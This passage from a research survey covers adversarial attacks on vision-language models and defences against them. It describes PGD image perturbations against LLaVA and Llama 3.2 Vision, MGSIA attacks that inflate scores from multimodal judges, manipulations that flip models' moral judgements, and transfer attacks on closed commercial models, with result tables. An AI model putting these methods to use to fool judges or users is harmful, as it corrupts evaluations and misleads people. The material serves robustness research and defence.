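Defenders can also try to remove an attack before the model processes the input. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of a PGD perturbation, and a grammar checker may correct a badly chosen word. In *SoK*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested both defenses on CLIP, using caption search on Flickr30K. The text attack was BERT-Attack with one changed word. With no attack or cleaning, accuracy was 77.9%.

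| Attack | No cleaning | JPEG | Grammar checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 61.8% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.9% |
| Image | 28.8% | 78.3% | 28.2% | 78.6% |
| Both, separate attack | 17.0% | 58.3% | 17.5% | 60.3% |
| Both, Co-Attack | 6.6% | 50.0% | 7.3% | 51.8% |

JPEG compression completely undoes the image attack. The grammar checker does little against the text attack, probably because BERT-Attack substitutes words that fit the sentence. If the two attacks had independent effects after cleaning, accuracy would be about 63%. Accuracy is close to that under the separate attack, at 60.3%, but only 51.8% under Co-Attack, so coordination keeps some of its benefit after cleaning.

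These attacks do not seem to take the cleaning into account. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which masks gradients. Athalye and colleagues showed how to get around this kind of masking, so an adaptive attack would probably lower the figures for JPEG. Cleaning can also do harm. Reducing the number of colour levels in the unaltered pictures lowered accuracy under the text attack from 61.8% to 48.9%.

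Ren and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they tested attacks made on one model against another. In retrieval, JPEG compression and fewer colour levels helped little, while text defences reduced the attacks' success most. But these text defences delete the words the attacker changed or replace them with random strings, and a real defender would first have to find those words. The type of attack may explain the rest of the difference, since much of the success of attacks that transfer to CLIP comes from altered captions, which image compression cannot repair.

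More recent work trains the cleaning step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes CoDefend, which trains an image purifier together with protective text placed before the user's prompt.

### The cost in accuracy on unaltered inputs

Most of these defences make the model less accurate on unaltered inputs. The table compares each defended model's accuracy on these inputs with the undefended model's.

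| Defence | Test | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 16 image datasets | 65.6% | 49.2% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 16 image datasets | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| TRAG, 2/255 | 16 image datasets | 65.6% | 59.6% |
| FARE and LEAF together | 13 image datasets | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| MMCoA, trained on ImageNet | 15 image datasets | 63.1% | 54.6% |
| VARMAT, one training set-up | Digits from images and sound | 69.0% | 62.2% |
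| Robust fusion | Detecting cars | 93.5% | 90.6% |

The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In tests by Cui and colleagues, TeCoA lowered accuracy on STL10, which has ten broad classes, from 97.3% to 90.2%. On Stanford Cars, where CLIP must distinguish car models, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 25.3%. Telling car models apart depends more on small visual details, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes may lose some of them.

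Accuracy on unaltered images also drops more when the defender trains for a larger budget. TeCoA averaged 56.3% after training at 1/255 and 37.5% after training at 4/255, while TRAG averaged 63.7% and 54.6%.

Robust fusion and VARMAT sometimes defend a model without lowering its accuracy on unaltered inputs. With robust fusion, accuracy on unaltered kitchen videos rose from 59.0% to 61.5%, and VARMAT's sentiment model was about a percentage point more accurate than the undefended one. MMCoA also raised accuracy on ImageNet, but its model was trained on that dataset, and accuracy fell on most of the other datasets.

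## What do these attacks do to vision-language models that generate text?

Most of the models discussed so far choose a label or rank a list, but LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision and commercial models such as GPT-5 write an answer word by word. This changes what an attacker optimizes and makes a wrong answer harder to recognise.

These models are fused models built around a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, a CLIP image encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches. A small projection network converts each patch's features into a list of numbers as long as a word embedding, and the language model processes these lists like 576 extra words next to the question. Llama 3.2 Vision instead keeps the image features outside the sequence of words and adds a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. These added layers feed image information into the processing of each word.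 In both designs, a change to the pixels can affect every word of the answer.

### From one label to a sequence of words

PGD works as before, but with a loss that covers the whole answer. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it as

J = −[ln P(y₁) + ln P(y₂) + … + ln P(y_T)]

where y₁ to y_T are the words of the correct answer. Each probability depends on the image, the question and the correct words before it. Suppose the correct answer is "a red bus" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is 1.02. If an altered image lowers the probability of "red" to 0.05, the loss rises to 3.32 and the model will probably name another colour.

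However, the loss covers only one wording, so PGD may make "red" unlikely while "maroon", which people might also accept, stays likely. Malik and colleagues therefore also use a stronger attack. It runs Auto-PGD against several accepted answers, then attacks the remaining hard cases again with more precise arithmetic.

Scoring has the same difficulty. VQAv2 lists ten human answers per question, and under its official rule an answer gets full marks if at least three people gave it. For captions, researchers usually report CIDEr.

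### PGD on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, December 2025) reports PGD attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions from VQAv2. The attacks changed only the images. The table gives accuracy, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Pixel budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
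|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% (7.0) | 36.2% (6.6) |
| 4/255 | 80.6% (6.8) | 32.4% (10.4) |
| 8/255 | 79.0% (8.4) | 33.0% (9.8) |
| 16/255 | 76.8% (10.6) | 36.2% (6.6) |
| 128/255 | 67.4% (20.0) | 37.4% (5.4) |
| 255/255 | 51.4% (36.0) | 31.4% (10.2, from 41.6%) |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust than LLaVA, though less accurate. They suggest that its cross-attention may help, and that its training on about six billion image-text pairs, compared with under a million for LLaVA, may too. But Llama lost more points of accuracy than LLaVA at 4/255 and 8/255, and it lost a larger share of its original accuracy at every budget up to 16/255 (24% against 8% at 4/255, for example). It lost a smaller share only at the two largest budgets, which allow clearly visible changes.

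Llama's low starting score also limits how far it can fall. Meta reports 75.2% for this model on VQAv2, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompt format or settings caused their lower score.

The scoring rule was also lenient, accepting any output that contained a human answer or was part of one. Taken literally, it would mark "I do not know" as correct wherever someone had answered "no".

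The attack was probably weak, since Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 37.4% as the perturbation limit increased from 4/255 to 128/255. Even at 255/255, which allows any change to the image, LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. PGD ran for only 5 to 30 steps. The loss, as printed, depends on the image and the question but does not include the correct answer, so the attack may not have targeted the answer.

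Other studies found much larger drops in accuracy. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) ran PGD on the same version of LLaVA at 2/255 and lowered its accuracy on VQAv2 from 88.6% to 59.3%. Malik and colleagues attacked the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B at 8/255, where Auto-PGD against a single answer lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 26.3% and the stronger attack lowered it to zero. The three studies probably score answers differently, but this is unlikely to explain a gap between 79% and zero at the same budget.

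### Changing words in the question

There seem to be no published tests of TextFooler on these models. In principle, the attack would need little adaptation, since it could use the probability of the correct answer as its score. If a commercial model returned only text, the attacker would not see this probability and would know only whether the answer had changed.

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) comes closest to a test of word substitution. The study used a GPT model to replace words with synonyms or words that suit the context in 1,000 questions of more than 20 words from MMMU, a set of university-level problems with pictures. It measured how often the answer changed as more words were replaced. The study also tried typos and irrelevant sentences, and found that larger models, which follow instructions better, changed their answers more often. A changed answer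 is not necessarily wrong, because the first answer may have been wrong. Unlike TextFooler, the study did not target the words that mattered most to each model.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses a milder test, rephrasing or translating a question without changing its meaning and comparing the answers.

Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had the model answer ten paraphrases of each question about an unaltered picture and took a vote among the answers. The vote was 85.0% accurate, compared with 86.2% for the original question. Ordinary rewording therefore does little harm on average, but the vote would hide a single paraphrase that fools the model, which is what an attacker looks for. The joint attack on LLaVA by Fang and colleagues does not test word replacement either, since it shifts the text's embedding instead.

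### Scores from multimodal judges

Developers also use these models as judges, for instance to rate how well a generated picture matches its description. An attacker then wants a higher score rather than a wrong answer. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to get such scores on 750 pictures made by DALL-E 3. One uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture matches the description. Two break the description into smaller questions, and the other three ask for a rating.

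The MGSIA attack runs 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. It raises the probability that the model answers "Yes" to questions about details in the description, and moves the model's internal features towards the average for pictures that received high scores. The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after the attack.

| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore (probability of "Yes") | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
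| DSG (yes-or-no questions) | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| TIFA (includes multiple choice) | 84.8 → 94.0 | 87.8 → 96.6 |
| VIEScore (rating) | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ (rating) | 84.3 → 88.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 |
| Another rating prompt | 84.8 → 88.3 | 81.0 → 94.0 |

The large gains on VQAScore and DSG are unsurprising, because the attack optimizes nearly the same questions that these methods use. Qwen's ratings are better evidence of a general weakness, since they rose by 11 to 13 points even though the attack never used Qwen's rating prompts.

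LLaVA's ratings rose much less, but this does not make it a more reliable judge, because its ratings seem to depend little on the picture. Blurring the pictures lowered Qwen's ratings by 7 to 12 points and changed LLaVA's by less than one. When asked for a brief safety rating of unsafe pictures, LLaVA gave an average of 78.1 before any attack, while Qwen gave 27.9. MGSIA raised Qwen's average to 83.3.

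Simpler changes had less effect. Random noise, black borders and boxes around objects moved the match scores by less than two points either way. So did two existing attacks, AttackVLM and Chain of Attack, which are designed to shift the picture's features toward the meaning of a target. Printing the description faintly over the picture raised LLaVA's VQAScore by 7.9 points but Qwen's by only 0.6. The best older approach, which used PGD to make the model more likely to write out the description, raised VQAScore by 16.8 points on LLaVA and 11.3 on Qwen.

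Pictures altered to fool the small models also worked on larger ones from the same family. VQAScore rose from 67.4 to 80.8 on LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 79.2 to 90.6 on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But on GPT-5, the three ratings rose by only 0.22, 0.70 and 0.02 points. Wang and colleagues call this successful deception, but such small differences could easily be due to chance.

### Moral judgements and visible cues

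*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulation changes the moral judgements that 23 open models make about pictured situations. The models have 2 to 38 billion parameters and include versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA and Gemma 3. The table shows how often each manipulation changed the judgement, given as the range of averages for personal, interpersonal and societal questions.

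| Manipulation | Judgements that changed |
|---|---|
| Add an invented justification to the question | 41–45% |
| Write the opening words of the model's answer | 62–64% |
| Contradict the model, for up to five turns | 58–60% |
| Print an invented justification on the picture | 23–27% |
| Add a symbol such as a tick or a cross to the picture | 12–13% |

Anyone would notice these cues, and no limit keeps the changes small. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out optimized pixel noise, so their finding that the models are manipulated more by text than by images does not show that synonym swaps are stronger than PGD. One text manipulation changes the model's output rather than its input, and another gives the user five chances to succeed.

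The two invented justifications allow a fairer comparison because they present the same kind of argument in either the question or the picture. The argument changed far more judgements when it appeared in the question, partly because some models read text in pictures poorly. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rates of changed judgements were 37–43% with the argument in the question and 3–5% with it in the picture, and Liu and colleagues attribute the model's apparent resistance to weak vision. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were much closer, at 34–41% and 29–33%.

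A changed judgement is also not always an error. The measure counts any change from the model's first answer, even if that answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues intended the invented justifications to leave the moral question unchanged, but they may add facts that a person would consider relevant.

### Attacks on current closed models

Attackers have no access to gradients for GPT, Claude or Gemini, so in recent studies researchers alter an image using open models and then upload it to the closed model. Most change a source picture so that open encoders give it features similar to those of a target picture, then ask the closed model to describe the result. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants.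 Because these are chosen examples, they do not show how often the attack works.

Other studies from 2026 report rates:

- *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success on 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no safer.
- *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% over three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of pictures per model.
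- *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The criterion for success in these studies is fairly loose. Usually another language model compares the descriptions of the altered picture and the target, and a partial match is enough. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the attack that succeeded 97% of the time scored only 0.48 on a stricter measure based on matching keywords. The GPT-5.6 study gives an average similarity of 54.2%. Many of the descriptions therefore probably include only part of the target scene.

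A low success rate may also reflect a weak attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the best earlier attack succeeded 25.0% of the time and the new one 55.7%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also finds that simple transfer works less well on commercial models and that combining several open models helps. Xu and colleagues used simple transfer, with images made by PGD on LLaVA. GPT-5 still answered 81% of the VQAv2 questions correctly, but the study gives no accuracy for the unaltered images, so it is unknown how much the attack lowered accuracy.

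### Robust image encoders

Malik and colleagues compared image encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the average CIDEr score on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets. The attack is the stronger version of Auto-PGD, at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
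| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on attacked ImageNet pictures | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on attacked images and their captions at very large scale, whereas FARE is constrained to keep its embeddings close to those of ordinary CLIP. Malik and colleagues conclude that this constraint limits FARE, and that robust training needs text as well as images. The results are consistent with both claims but don't rule out other explanations, because AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on far more data than FARE, and the ViT-B/16 encoder, which was trained without text, is also smaller.

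Adversarial training does not protect LLaVA if the encoder is ordinary CLIP. In this test, it lowered the caption score without an attack from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack at zero. The training adjusts the projection and the language model, which probably cannot recover information that the encoder has lost. But when the encoder was robust, retraining it at the same time lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

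Adding random noise to the picture before LLaVA processes it raised scores under attack with ordinary CLIP from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues caution that the noise does not protect against an attacker who fully knows the defence. Warning the model in the prompt that someone may have altered the picture hardly helped.

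### Defending the answer with several questions

An image attacked for one question may still give correct answers to others, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *QAVA*. PDA, the defence from Xu and colleagues, relies on this. It leaves the picture and the model unchanged and works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the question in five ways, mainly by swapping words for synonyms while keeping quantities, names and negation.
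2. It splits each version into three simpler questions.
3. The vision-language model answers all fifteen with the same picture.
4. The language model combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote decides among the five results.

In one example, an attack makes LLaVA choose "jeans" over "t shirt" as the main object in a picture. Asking about the garment's type and position returns the vote to "t shirt". PDA also defends against PGD with synonym swaps, which are TextFooler's basic technique.

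The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with PGD at 2/255.

| Defence | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% |
| Vote over ten paraphrases | 85.0% | 45.2% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% |

A plain vote over paraphrases recovered less than a point, so changing the words alone is not enough. JPEG compression by itself reached 68%, which suggests the perturbation was fragile.

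Xu and colleagues also ran attacks that average the loss over PDA's possible paraphrases and smaller questions, but accuracy with PDA fell only to between 70% and 74%. The attack that averaged over both lowered accuracy less than the one that averaged over the smaller questions alone, so the optimization probably didn't find the strongest attack. Their PGD attack was also weak against the undefended model, leaving it with 39% accuracy at 8/255, while Malik and colleagues reduced the same model to zero at that perturbation limit. PDA might do much worse against Malik and colleagues' attack.

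Rewording the question should help least when an attack ignores it and damages the image features. Xu and colleagues tested three black-box attacks, including one made on a separate image encoder, and PDA raised accuracy on VQAv2 by only two to four points. These attacks had also done less damage, so there was less accuracy to recover.

PDA also slows the model down. In a test with LLaVA-1.5-13B, it raised the time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. The fastest variant, which only rewrites the question and takes a vote, needed 5.5 seconds. That variant raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 under attack from 47.2% to 58.4%.
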